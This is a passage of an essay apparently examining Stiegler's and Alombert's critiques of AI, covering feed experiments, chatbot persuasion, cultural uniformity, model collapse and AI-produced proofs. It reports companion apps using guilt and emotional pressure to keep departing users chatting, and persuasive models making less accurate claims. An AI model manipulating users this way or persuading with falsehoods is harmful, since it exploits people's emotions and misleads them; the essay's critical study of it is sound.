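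Alombert thinks chatbots seem like people largely because they use the word "I". Even a chatbot that states it isn't human gives the impression, by saying "I", of someone who can reflect on himself. Users then confide in it and ask for advice about love, health and politics. Other people get bored, disagree or need something in return, and Alombert argues that this friction changes us. In Winnicott's theory, a transitional object such as a teddy bear helps a small child cope with separation from its mother. But a companion chatbot is always available, so Alombert calls it an "anti-transitional" object that makes separation harder.

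Alombert also finds something new in generative AI. Feeds only selected from material made mostly by people. With generative AI, one model can write a request, a second can answer it, and a third can use the answer, so that texts circulate without anyone interpreting them.

She says less about a difference between the feed and chatbots that counts against her argument. The man on the video app typed nothing, whereas a chatbot user normally has to put a wish into words before anything happens. Rouvroy and Berns thought the feed's power came from bypassing this step. If chatbots do harm people, they must often do so in another way, after people have said what they want.

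### What experiments with feeds have found

Researchers can test part of Stiegler's claim by asking people whether they want what the software chose for them. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm selected with the newest posts from accounts that users followed. The algorithm favoured posts that were angry or hostile to the other political side. Users didn't prefer the political posts it selected, and said that such posts made them feel worse about their opponents. This is good evidence that reacting to something is different from wanting it, since the software was built to predict reactions and, as a result, served people's stated preferences less well.

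It is harder to show that feeds change what people think. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to give a random group of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, so the algorithmic ranking did affect their behaviour. But their political attitudes and hostility to the other party hardly differed from those of people who kept the usual feed.

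Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Science*, made a more precise change without a platform's help. Their browser extension used a language model to find posts on X expressing hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes, then moved those posts up or down in the feed. The experiment ran for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign, with 1,256 participants. Seeing fewer such posts made people warmer towards the other party, and seeing more made them colder, in each case by about two points on a 100-point scale. The effects were similar for Republicans and Democrats.

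Two points is a small change for one person, too small to fit a word like "neuropower", which suggests something close to control. But reordering posts for only ten days was enough to produce it, and a platform could do the same to hundreds of millions of people. Piccardi and colleagues didn't show that the effect would keep growing. It may level off quickly, in which case years on such a feed would have little more effect than ten days.

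*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier et al., 2026) may explain why switching off a ranking can seem to have no effect. In 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted towards conservative positions on several issues, but people who moved the other way didn't shift back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. The feed had therefore changed users' later choices, which is roughly what we would expect from Stiegler's account. But neither switch changed people's party identification, and a user who follows an activist may simply have found someone they agree with.

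These experiments measured time, attitudes and stated preferences. None measured whether people form fewer expectations or desires of their own, which is harder to do. A more direct test would ask users to write down what they hope to find before opening an app, then compare their answers with what they watched. If Stiegler is right, people who have spent months on a ranked feed should find it harder to say what they hope to find than people on a chronological one.

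### Persuasion and attachment in conversation

The measured effects of conversation are larger. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. People can tell a researcher they have changed their minds without giving anything up, so the donations are better evidence that software can move people to act.

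Yet the persuasion doesn't seem to depend much on profiles. In an earlier set of experiments with about 77,000 people, published in *Science* in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring messages to the individual added little. Models persuaded mainly by producing many relevant claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This is almost the reverse of what Rouvroy described, which was a feed whose signals provoke a reflex. The chatbot gives reasons, some of them false, to a person who is reading and thinking about them. Plato's complaint about the Sophists fits this better than the theory of algorithmic governmentality does. The experimenters had asked the models to persuade, so the results show what somebody could do with a chatbot, not what happens when a user asks one for something else, such as a recipe.

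The evidence on attachment is mixed. Fang and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks and randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. Participants who used it longer each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. Alombert fears this pattern, but participants chose how long to use ChatGPT, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

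De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, come closer to showing a cause. They studied how popular companion apps replied when users said goodbye, and found that more than a third of the replies used emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint that the user was about to miss something. In experiments, such replies led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after the goodbye. People stayed mainly because they were curious or annoyed, not because they were enjoying the conversation. Stiegler's contrast between reflex and desire describes this well, but the timing differs from his account because these users had decided to leave, and said so, before the app replied.

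## Does AI make culture more uniform?

If millions of people watch, read and write using software that predicts what is likely, their tastes and writing may drift towards the same average. Stiegler feared this levelling, and in his last years he described it as entropy, a term from physics.

### Entropy and artificial organs

A hot cup of coffee loses heat until it is the same temperature as the room, and it never heats up again by itself. Physicists say that entropy has risen, which means, roughly, that differences have evened out. A living human body resists this for a while. It keeps itself at 37 degrees by eating, but it gives off heat and waste, so entropy still rises overall. Stiegler used "negentropy" for the local and temporary creation or upkeep of order and difference against this tendency to even out.

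People also defer entropy with tools and machines, which Lotka called exosomatic organs. In *For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society*, Stiegler describes these organs as "always both entropic and negentropic", which restates the idea of the *pharmakon* in physical terms. A refrigerator keeps milk fresh for a week, but it heats the kitchen, and a power station may burn gas to run it. According to Stiegler, no biological law tells people how to arrange such organs. Economic life selects among them, and he thought knowledge had to supply the criteria.

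He then applied the same word to culture. He renamed the Anthropocene, the proposed geological age of human influence, the "Entropocene", and blamed it for an "unsustainable leveling of all values". He also mentioned the loss of cultural diversity alongside the loss of biodiversity.

A physicist can measure the entropy of a cup of coffee, but it's unclear what anyone would measure in a culture. Stiegler admitted this and answered that negentropy is always relative to an observer and a locality, so the same thing can be entropic from one angle and negentropic from another. That is a fair warning, but it lets a critic call almost any change entropic by choosing the angle. To find out whether AI makes culture more uniform, we need a definition of entropy that gives the same answer whoever applies it. The mathematician Claude Shannon provided one in 1948 that can be applied to words.

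### Do probable words drive out unusual ones?

Alombert argues that language models favour likely sequences of words, while new ideas begin as unlikely ones. She goes so far as to say that predictive algorithms eliminate "toutes les singularités et les nouveautés" (everything singular and everything new). Longo similarly writes in *La créativité du vivant face à l'émergence des corrélations* that the mathematics of these models imposes averages, a kind of mechanised common sense.

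Suppose a model is completing the sentence "Time is a ..." and gives "river" a probability of 0.5, "thief" 0.3 and "weaver" 0.2. Shannon's entropy measures how varied its answers will be:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

To calculate H, we multiply each word's probability by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, add the results and change the sign. Here H = 0.50 + 0.52 + 0.46, or about 1.49 bits. If the model always wrote "river", H would be 0. If all three words were equally likely, H would be about 1.58, the maximum for three words.

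Developers can change this variety with a setting called temperature. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, it squares the probabilities, which gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. After rescaling, "river" has a probability of about 0.66, "thief" 0.24 and "weaver" 0.10, and the entropy falls to 1.23 bits.

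A low temperature favours the common word, but "weaver" still appears one time in ten. Small shifts add up over a longer text. If the program makes ten such choices, the chance of getting the most common word every time is about one in a thousand at the original probabilities and one in 66 at the lower temperature. Some settings do remove rare words altogether. With "top-p" sampling at 0.8, for example, the program keeps only the most likely words that together reach a probability of 0.8, so "weaver" can never appear.

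Alombert is therefore right about the tendency but wrong to say that everything singular disappears. Longo would not consider the surviving "weaver" creative, since it appears only by chance. He compares such results to hurricanes and clouds, whose shapes are always new but not creative. His objection is reasonable for random outcomes such as dice rolls, but it concerns what counts as creativity. The variety of what people read and write is a separate matter that we can measure.

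### Which kind of uniformity is entropic?

The calculation gives an entropy of zero for a model that always writes "river", whose text is perfectly uniform. This is awkward for Stiegler, who calls uniformity entropic, as if it meant high entropy. Confusingly, statisticians call a distribution "uniform" when every word is equally likely, which is when entropy is highest.

His usage makes more sense if we look at differences between places. Suppose 90% of people in one town say that time is a river and 10% say that it is a thief, while in a second town the proportions are reversed. The towns could lose this difference by mixing until half the people in each use each metaphor, or the second town could copy the first.

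| | Entropy within each town | Entropy of both towns together | Difference between the towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.47 bits | 1.00 bits | 0.53 bits |
| After mixing | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits | 0 |
| After copying | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 |

The last column is the second minus the first. It measures how much a person's metaphor tells us about which town they come from.

Mixing fits Stiegler's use of "entropy" because, as with the coffee and the room, entropy rises within each town while the difference between them disappears. Copying also removes that difference, but it doesn't fit his usage because entropy falls or stays the same everywhere. He would surely have regretted both, and the lost difference is the best candidate for what he wanted to protect, since he insisted that negentropy belongs to a locality. Yuk Hui raises a related concern in arguing for a diversity of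 technologies.

This defence only partly works. The difference between towns is not itself entropy, and losing it isn't always bad. After mixing, people in each town hear both metaphors, which a translator would count as a success. A chatbot might introduce a reader to expressions from another language, or it might give everybody the same stock answer. Calling both effects "entropic" obscures the difference, so it is better to measure variety within each group, across everyone's work combined, and between groups.

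### The "Artificial Hivemind"

The best-known evidence that models give stock answers comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots, such as a request for a motto, and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models. Each model answered each request 50 times. To measure how similar two answers were, the researchers used another program to turn each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The maximum similarity score is 1, and answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

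When a model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. If this is typical, people won't avoid stock answers by switching to another company's chatbot.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores exaggerate the problem. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and many words, so they score as similar even when their ideas differ. When the researchers compared only answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the typical similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. But pairs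 in the original data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real.

They also re-examined the study's most famous example. Jiang and colleagues had asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and reported two main clusters, rivers and weavers. In a larger set of answers from the same project, Schaeffer and colleagues found that 90% compared time to a river and only about 3% to weaving. When they tested 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers used a river. There were many other metaphors, but each was uncommon. The original description of two main clusters was therefore wrong, but the corrected results still show little diversity.

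Jiang and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so their experiment can't show whether models' answers are less varied than those of the people whose writing they might replace. "Time is a river" goes back at least to Heraclitus, and many human writers might choose it often too.

Better prompts make the answers somewhat less uniform. Schaeffer and colleagues asked the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid whatever metaphor most models would produce. Among the answers they could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of different ideas rose only slightly, which could be due to chance. It seems easier to get a model to use the most common idea less often than to get it to produce more ideas.

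### What happens to people's writing

Other experiments do include people. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared students' ideas with GPT-4's for products that college students could buy for under $50. Potential customers rated how likely they were to buy each one. The AI ideas scored higher on average and were seven times as likely to rank in the top 10%. Rewriting the students' ideas in GPT-4's style made no meaningful difference, so the AI's advantage didn't come from writing better sales pitches.

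However, the AI ideas were more alike as a set. This may not matter to a company that needs one good product, but it might matter to a whole industry using the same model, because every firm would be searching the same part of the market. Terwiesch and colleagues found that newer models produced more diverse ideas, though still less diverse than people's. They got close to human diversity by combining models from several companies, giving the models different personas, or asking them to reason in steps. Generating 1,000 ideas instead of 100 also produced a wider range, but AI still had difficulty reaching some of the areas people had explored.

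The gain from combining different companies' models is evidence against a strict reading of the "hivemind", in which another model would add almost nothing. But most people don't consult several models for everyday writing such as a birthday message.

In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) studied what happens when people write with AI's help. They asked 644 native and non-native speakers of English for metaphors about experiences such as watching the worst film they had ever seen. One group wrote alone. A second group first saw five metaphors from GPT-4o, which they could use, change or ignore. A third group invented their own metaphors and got help only with explaining them.

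The metaphors became more alike when AI supplied the ideas. When it only helped with the explanations, the metaphors stayed about as varied as those of people who wrote alone, but the explanations became more similar. This result is useful because critics often treat having ideas and expressing them as the same activity. A writer whose style becomes somewhat less individual can still contribute an idea that nobody else had.

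The experiment is also similar to the example of the two towns. Without AI, non-native speakers produced a more varied collection than native speakers, scoring 0.398 against 0.421 on a measure of similarity where lower means more varied. When AI supplied the ideas, the scores were 0.451 and 0.457, so both groups became less varied and the gap between them nearly closed. That resembles copying more than mixing. But the test of whether AI had narrowed the gap was inconclusive, and two groups can be equally varied without having the same ideas. The result is therefore only weak evidence of the levelling Stiegler feared.

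Dong and Yakura asked 351 other people to rate the metaphors without telling them about the AI. The AI's ideas raised ratings for aptness and explanation in both groups, and also raised native speakers' ratings for novelty and surprise. Each writer therefore had a reason to take the suggestions, even though the collection became more uniform when everyone did. A reader who sees only one of these metaphors can't notice the loss of variety.

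Dong and Yakura had models imitate the participants, based on details of their real backgrounds, and every simulated collection was less varied than every human one. Raising GPT-4o mini's temperature to 2 made its output more varied, but about one word in seven was gibberish.

*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a review that combines earlier experiments, also finds that ideas produced with AI were less diverse, on average by about 0.86 standard deviations, a large effect. But it combined only six results, and the plausible range is from 0.40 to 1.33. Dong and Yakura's study is also a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and the writers it studied used a 2024 model for about 20 minutes.

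People who take ideas from the same model for the same task will therefore probably produce more similar work, but this doesn't show that a culture is becoming more uniform. Experimenters give everybody the same task, whereas people ordinarily ask for help with different things, and some use AI to write what they could not have written before. To measure the effect on a culture, researchers would have to compare what whole communities publish over several years and separate the effect of AI from other influences, such as ranked feeds.

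### When models learn from models

Alombert expects the effect to grow as generated text becomes training data for later models. Researchers call the extreme version "model collapse". According to *RAG Collapse* (2026), Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained on their own output give less and less diverse answers and eventually produce text unlike the original data.

It illustrates the cause with a die. Suppose we roll a fair die ten times and never get a 2. If we make a new die whose probabilities match those ten rolls, it can never show a 2. At least one number will be missing from ten rolls of a fair die about 73% of the time. If we keep making new dice from the rolls of the last one, more numbers disappear, and none can return. Eventually only one is left, and the entropy has fallen from 2.58 bits to zero. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls the same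 end point in a language model "total collapse".

Model collapse removes rare patterns first. *Context Collapse* (2026) explains that a model's average performance can still look normal at this point, so developers could miss the early stage. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this loss would hurt communities with little text online more than others. A turn of phrase from a small language appears rarely, so a few unlucky samples could remove it. The fear of collapse is therefore connected to Stiegler's concern for localities, since the patterns that survive would mostly belong to the groups that write the most.

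But the die loses its numbers only because each new die replaces everything that came before. Developers don't have to discard earlier data this way. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse no longer occurred when researchers kept the human data and added generated text to it. In the example, this would mean keeping the record of the first die, which includes some 2s. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes research in which regularly adding new human data also prevented collapse.

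The remedy isn't certain to work. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports that some researchers have found that collapse persists even when developers mix human and generated data, and that others argue that accumulating data only delays it. These researchers may partly mean different things by "model collapse", since *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* counts at least four meanings of the term. In one, a model's output shrinks to a few common answers, while in another its errors grow without limit, which could happen even if its answers remained varied.

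*Dream machine* (2026), an essay on AI and the creative industries, calls the published evidence on models that people use "mixed" as of mid-2026. Terwiesch and colleagues found that newer models produce more diverse ideas, which counts against a steady decline in diversity, though the finding covers only one kind of task. Alombert's prediction will probably come true if developers let generated text crowd out human writing, but they have a commercial reason not to.

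Collecting fresh human text may get harder. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors through a crowdsourcing service, then suspected that most of the answers had come from language models and left them out. Developers who want new human writing will face the same problem. Old books and web pages can keep old expressions in the data, but they can't supply the new ones that a language also needs.

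### New theorems from a machine

Alombert's claim that algorithms eliminate everything new is harder to defend. Longo made a more specific argument about mathematics in 2025, writing that every new proof requires new concepts and structures, and that language models cannot produce proofs by contradiction, which assume the opposite of a claim and derive an absurdity. The second point was already doubtful, since chatbots can write out the classic proof by contradiction that the square root of 2 is irrational. Longo could answer that this proof was in their training data, but that answer would not apply to solutions to previously unsolved problems.

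OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents an internal AI system's proof that a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down under the equations that describe how fluids move. The question had been open for roughly 90 years. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) accepts the result in its headline but adds that it is "not without controversy".

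OpenAI also released a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. This check is strong evidence that the steps are valid, but people still have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one they wanted to prove. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code and the written paper don't match. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

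On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results. One is a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, about turning an infinitely thin needle within the smallest possible area, in any number of dimensions. OpenAI released the material for mathematicians to begin examining. Another disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* says this proof came with Lean code, and that a group including two of the hypothesis's original proposers would verify and explain it. Until experts report on them, both results are less settled than the Navier–Stokes result.

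The third result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI says its model proved that the theory has a sound mathematical basis. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five outside physicists said on 10 November that they were satisfied, after checking that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem. They had not released the 1,147-page written proof, which they said they "do not claim to fully understand". The second half of the problem, the "mass gap", remains open.

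These results imply that either the machine invented new concepts or Longo is wrong that every new proof needs them. The Yang–Mills proof suggests that he is wrong, because it builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished the work by the 1990s. Longo would have to give up that claim, but he could still say that inventing a new way of looking at a problem is a greater achievement than completing someone else's programme.

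A system trained to produce likely text can still find something unlikely if it makes enough attempts. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of writing a correct proof. If it tries 30,000 times, it has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and a program like Lean can identify the correct proof. OpenAI's system may not have worked this way. Poets have no such program for checking metaphors, so a reader has to find the good one among the ordinary ones.

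In *For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society*, Stiegler allowed that machines might sometimes certify new knowledge by analysis, which is a good description of Lean. But he still left it to people to interpret that knowledge. The five physicists had to judge whether the code stated the right problem, and mathematicians still have to work out what the proofs teach them. Stiegler would probably also have noticed that the physicists were vouching for a proof they didn't fully understand.

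None of these theorems shows whether AI makes people's work more alike. An answer can be entirely new and still be given to a thousand people. This does little harm in mathematics, where one correct proof is enough for everybody, but a metaphor that everybody uses becomes a cliché. Mathematicians would have more reason to worry if they all began to approach open problems the way one company's model suggests. Researchers could look for this by giving many mathematicians the same unsolved problem, letting half of them use the model, and counting how many different approaches each half tries.

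## What Stiegler meant by artificial stupidity

Stiegler used the term "artificial stupidity" for the destruction of human knowledge and judgement by the same techniques that had made them possible. He saw lost skills, automatic prediction and cultural levelling as parts of this larger harm. He summarised the argument in a lecture in Shanghai on 23 November 2018, four years before the release of ChatGPT (Stiegler, 2018).

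### The argument of the Shanghai lecture

Stiegler begins by postulating that "all noetic intelligence is artificial". He grants that living things in general are intelligent, because their behaviour serves goals, conscious or not. A bacterium that swims towards sugar is intelligent in this sense. People can also reflect, judge and invent, which he calls noetic intelligence and thinks grew out of making things. He dates its preconditions to about three million years ago and its arrival to about forty thousand years ago, with the first works of art. Following the prehistorian Marc Azéma, he says that animals dream too, but that humans also draw their dreams, write them down and eventually build them. Today's AI continues a process that had already produced writing, telescopes and calculating machines.

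Stiegler next claims that natural intelligence can't be stupid. It can only fail, "which means, ultimately, to die". This is an odd claim in French, where *bêtise* (stupidity) comes from *bête* (beast). It is also too strong. A young owl that misses a vole usually gets another chance and improves. Some chimpanzees crack nuts with stones and pass the habit on, so a group could presumably lose it. But a weaker premise is enough for Stiegler's argument. People can lose abilities to things they have made, because so much of what they know depends on artefacts, whereas most of an owl's abilities are in its body and can't be lost this way.

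It follows that a change in the artefacts could destroy some of the knowledge. This is sound as a claim about what is possible. Stiegler then applies it to networked computing, which manages behaviour on a vast scale and uses what people know. He concludes that artificial stupidity is "what persists in accelerating entropy instead of deferring it". He thinks it does this by destroying knowledge, the only thing that can set a society on a better course.

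Wikipedia shows how a technique could damage the knowledge it depends on. Suppose a chatbot learns from articles that volunteers wrote, and then answers readers' questions so well that they stop visiting the site. Fewer visitors become volunteers, the articles go out of date, and the next chatbot learns from worse material. Alombert and colleagues discuss this danger in their published conversation. Alombert compares AI companies to mining companies, because they take encyclopedia articles, journalism and books without paying to renew the supply. Unlike ore, an article isn't used up when a company copies it, but people may lose their reason to write new ones.

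### Digital pheromones and the ant-state

Stiegler uses the term "digital pheromones" for the traces that three and a half billion connected people were leaving online, which companies collect and exploit. He doesn't spell out the comparison with ants. An ant that finds food leaves a trail of scent on its way home. Other ants follow the trail and add to it, so the colony can settle on a good route without any ant comparing routes. A navigation app works in a similar way. Each phone reports how fast its driver is moving, and the app sends other drivers around traffic jams. They may all get home sooner without having to know the town.

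The comparison leaves out ownership. A scent trail is open to every ant in the colony, but a company controls the drivers' data and decides what makes one route better than another.

Stiegler says that Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, already feared in 1948 that it could lead to a "fascist ant-state". Wiener did publish *Cybernetics* that year, but the passage Stiegler cites comes from a later book, *The Human Use of Human Beings*. There Wiener blames "worshipers of efficiency" rather than cybernetics. These people would like to give each person a fixed function from childhood. They existed before computers and could build an ant-state without them. One of Wiener's examples is the head of a laboratory who assigns each subordinate a single problem and resents any thinking beyond it.

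Wiener uses anatomy to explain why fixed functions suit ants. An insect's hard shell and poor breathing system keep it small, which leaves little room for a complex nervous system. Metamorphosis also wipes out most of what the larva might have learned. Humans, by contrast, may spend forty per cent of their lives learning, and Wiener writes that a person confined to repeating the same functions "will not even be a good ant".

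Wiener calls the ant "essentially stupid" because it can't learn much, although biologists have since found that ants learn more than he supposed. On Stiegler's premise, an ant can't be stupid. Wiener means that the ant lacks the ability to learn much, while Stiegler fears that people who have this ability will live as though they lacked it. This can happen without a dictator. A driver with a navigation app can go anywhere she likes, so she is less likely to notice what she has stopped learning than a worker whose boss forbids him to think.

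### Other uses of the phrase

Programmers and journalists also use the term "artificial stupidity", usually in a different sense from Stiegler's. Mróz (2019) distinguishes the meanings in *The Pharmacological Significance of Mechanical Intelligence and Artificial Stupidity*.

| What "artificial stupidity" refers to | Example |
|---|---|
| Software that does one narrow task, as opposed to "true" AI | A spam filter |
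| Mistakes that programmers add on purpose | A program that says "uh…" to seem human |
| A machine that fails at its job | Fabio, a robot notorious for its social incompetence |
| A machine's lack of moral judgement | Software that obeys a harmful instruction to the letter |
| Statistics without a grasp of causes | A recommender that assumes the future will repeat the past |
| People who think less because of their tools | Adults who follow a faulty robot in an emergency |
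| Rising entropy in an economy of closed systems | A few companies that dominate online services |

Only the last two rows are close to Stiegler's meaning. Engineers could correct every fault in the first five rows without solving the problem that concerned him. They might make it worse, because people have less reason to keep practising a skill when the machine rarely fails.

Deliberate mistakes are the strangest item in the table. A machine that multiplies two long numbers instantly reveals that it is a machine in a Turing test, where it has to pass for a human in conversation, so its programmers must make it slower or less accurate. Stiegler comes close to this meaning in Shanghai. While listing forms of artificial stupidity, he describes software from IRCAM that sang the Queen of the Night's aria from Mozart's *The Magic Flute* with only "right" notes, and says that the result was unbearable.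 Music needs some faults, but a fault that improves the music destroys nobody's knowledge, so it doesn't belong on the same list.

In *Stupidity*, Lushetich distinguishes two ways software wastes human judgement. In the first, a careless programmer files the United Kingdom under "B" for "Britain", and users have to scroll through a menu to find it. In the second, which she calls over-determination, a bank's program rejects a loan application on crude criteria, and nobody at the bank can change the result. The menu is only annoying, but the loan program comes closer to Stiegler's concern because an employee may see that the decision is wrong and be unable to act on what she knows.

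### Functional stupidity

Stiegler tells his Shanghai audience that artificial stupidity is what Alvesson and Spicer (2012) call "functional stupidity". *A Stupidity-Based Theory of Organizations* defines this as an organisationally supported lack of reflexivity, justification and substantive reasoning. Suppose a hospital tells a manager to shorten its waiting list. She shows functional stupidity if she never questions the target, asks nobody for the reasons behind it, and thinks only about the length of the list, not about whether patients are getting better.

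Economists and psychologists had already explained poor decisions by factors such as a lack of time or information. Alvesson and Spicer add that relations of power can also limit thinking. Even a highly intelligent employee may learn which questions annoy her superiors and stop asking them.

Alvesson and Spicer call this stupidity functional because it has benefits, which Stiegler leaves out. People who set their doubts aside feel more certain, work together more smoothly and often advance their careers. A hospital whose staff debated every rule each morning would treat few patients. Alvesson and Spicer also think functional stupidity can undermine itself, because employees may start talking about the gap when the official story departs too far from what they see.

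Stiegler is wrong to equate this with artificial stupidity. A company can discourage questions without using computers. The manager also still has the ability she isn't using, and may be good at criticising the hospital's targets outside work. Her silence would lead to a destruction of knowledge only if abilities people don't use at work eventually disappear, or if their successors never acquire them. Stiegler doesn't try to show either in the lecture.

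The concept does help explain Alan Greenspan, whom Stiegler called a proletarian even though Greenspan had stubbornly kept to a theory. Alvesson and Spicer mention the financial industry's faith in complex models before the 2008 crisis as a case of knowledgeable people who could reflect but refrained from doing so. That description fits Greenspan better than "proletarian" does.

### Alombert's revision

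Alombert took the phrase "artificial stupidity" for the title of her 2025 book, *De la bêtise artificielle*, but changed its emphasis. In the conversation with her and her colleagues, Alombert says that asking whether an algorithm is stupid or intelligent is like asking whether a chair is sitting or standing. People sit on chairs, and people become stupid or intelligent partly through the devices they use.

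This is a good way to stop readers from mistaking her book for a complaint about chatbots' errors. It is less convincing as a claim about meaning, because we can test whether a program solves a problem but not whether a chair is sitting. Citéphilo's *La bêtise artificielle* (2025), the announcement of a talk she gave, goes further and claims that artificial intelligence does not exist. But the systems that have begun to prove new theorems have real abilities, whatever we call them. Alombert doesn't need to deny this, because her argument requires only that we can infer little from a machine's ability about how it affects the people around it.

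By stupidity she means partly the destruction of mental capacities, but above all the production of bland, meaningless content. She calls it "une perte collective de sens" (a collective loss of meaning) and says it isn't a deficiency in anyone's intellect. She began to worry about this in 2022, when it became possible to generate so much text and so many images that the ones worth reading or seeing could become hard to find. People now call such material "AI slop". She argues that music platforms have a motive to recommend it because they can avoid paying musicians.

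Alombert's revision places the harm in what people share rather than in the individual. A listener with as good an ear as ever may still stop looking for new songs because too many of the ones she tries are filler. Alombert sees a similar problem with evidence. Once anyone can generate a convincing recording, people may believe a false one or dismiss a true one as fake. They would then lose a way of settling disputes, even if nobody's reasoning had got worse.

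### Generated papers

Alombert's most striking case comes from an article in The Atlantic. A large machine-learning conference in 2026 received a flood of submissions, many generated by AI. By her account, there were too few people to read them all, so the organisers used AI to write reviews too. Some researchers then received reviews that quoted sentences their papers didn't contain. The story illustrates her fear that texts will circulate without anyone interpreting them. But one conference doesn't show how common this is, and some people were still interpreting the texts, since the researchers who complained had evidently read their reviews.

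In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, published in *Science*, Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) analysed papers from three large preprint servers, where researchers post work before peer review. They used software to estimate which researchers had begun writing with language models, and found that those researchers went on to post more papers. More complex prose went with a better chance of journal publication among papers written without a model, but with a worse chance among papers written with one.

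This is close to what a collective loss of meaning would look like. Sophisticated prose used to take effort and skill, so it gave a busy editor some indication of how much care had gone into the research. It indicates much less if anyone can get it from a chatbot in a minute. Readers have lost this shared signal and have more papers to read.

But the result also counts against the idea that scientists' judgement has collapsed. The relationship could reverse only because reviewers kept rejecting well-written papers that had little substance. The models also had some good effects. Output rose considerably among researchers who weren't native speakers of English, and authors who used the models cited a wider range of earlier work. The comparison is observational, however. Software can misjudge who used a model, and ambitious researchers may have adopted models just when they were about to publish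 more anyway.

### From "can" to "does"

In the Shanghai lecture, Stiegler mostly treats artificial stupidity as a possibility. He says that artificial intelligence "can also generate an artificial stupidity", and he calls the existence of this possibility the question that must guide his audience. He also says that people could use algorithms to defer entropy. When he then adds that "in the current model, however, the criteria of value are entropic", he treats the possibility as a fact about the present economy.

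He gives little support for this step. He mentions "social cooling", the idea that people who know they leave a permanent record avoid saying anything risky, and a claim by John Pfaltz that entropy is rising in social networks. Neither is evidence that people know less. He also needs to show that companies select for something that discourages learning, that people learn less as a result, and that schools or other institutions don't make up for it. All three may be true, but he doesn't argue for them in the lecture.

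Elsewhere Stiegler describes the harm as already done. In *For a Neganthropology*, he writes that digital automatons "have succeeded in short-circuiting the deliberative functions of the mind". This can't be true without exception, because people can still read his book and deliberate about it. Mróz is a little more cautious when he writes that AI at the moment produces "mostly artificial stupidity", but he gives no count to support "mostly".

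In one of the experiments Mróz cites, adults followed an emergency robot's guidance even after learning that it could make dangerous mistakes. This shows that people can suspend their judgement while a machine is present, but it doesn't show that they have lost it.

The school trial in Turkey supports the claim that an ordinary chat window does produce artificial stupidity, not just that it can. It doesn't support that claim for the version that gave hints, so we have to judge present AI one use at a time.

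### Who is to blame?

"Stupidity" sounds like an insult to the person who has lost something, whereas "proletarianisation" at least suggests that an owner has taken it from a worker. A teenager who has spent the evening on a video feed could reasonably feel accused. Some of what Stiegler wrote encourages this reading. In a passage that Mróz translates, he says that stupidity par excellence is cowardice, which hides behind a cynical attitude and "rationalizes its laziness".

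In the rest of the passage, Stiegler instead attacks people who say that nothing can be done about stupidity, and he includes Derrida among them. He thinks it equally stupid to believe that anyone could abolish stupidity for good. He compares the struggle against it to the labour of Sisyphus, whose rock always rolls back down. He calls those who have given up the struggle cowards, whether they are philosophers, ministers or teenagers.

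Alombert blames companies. When Lemoine asks why she speaks of AI only as a poison, she answers that the algorithmic technology could be a remedy or a poison, but that the business model of the companies now deploying it is "intrinsèquement toxique" (intrinsically toxic). This is fairer to users, and it keeps Stiegler's principle that no technique is bad in itself. It also commits her to a prediction we could check, that a similar chatbot would do less harm if a public library or a non-profit offered it without trying to maximise use.

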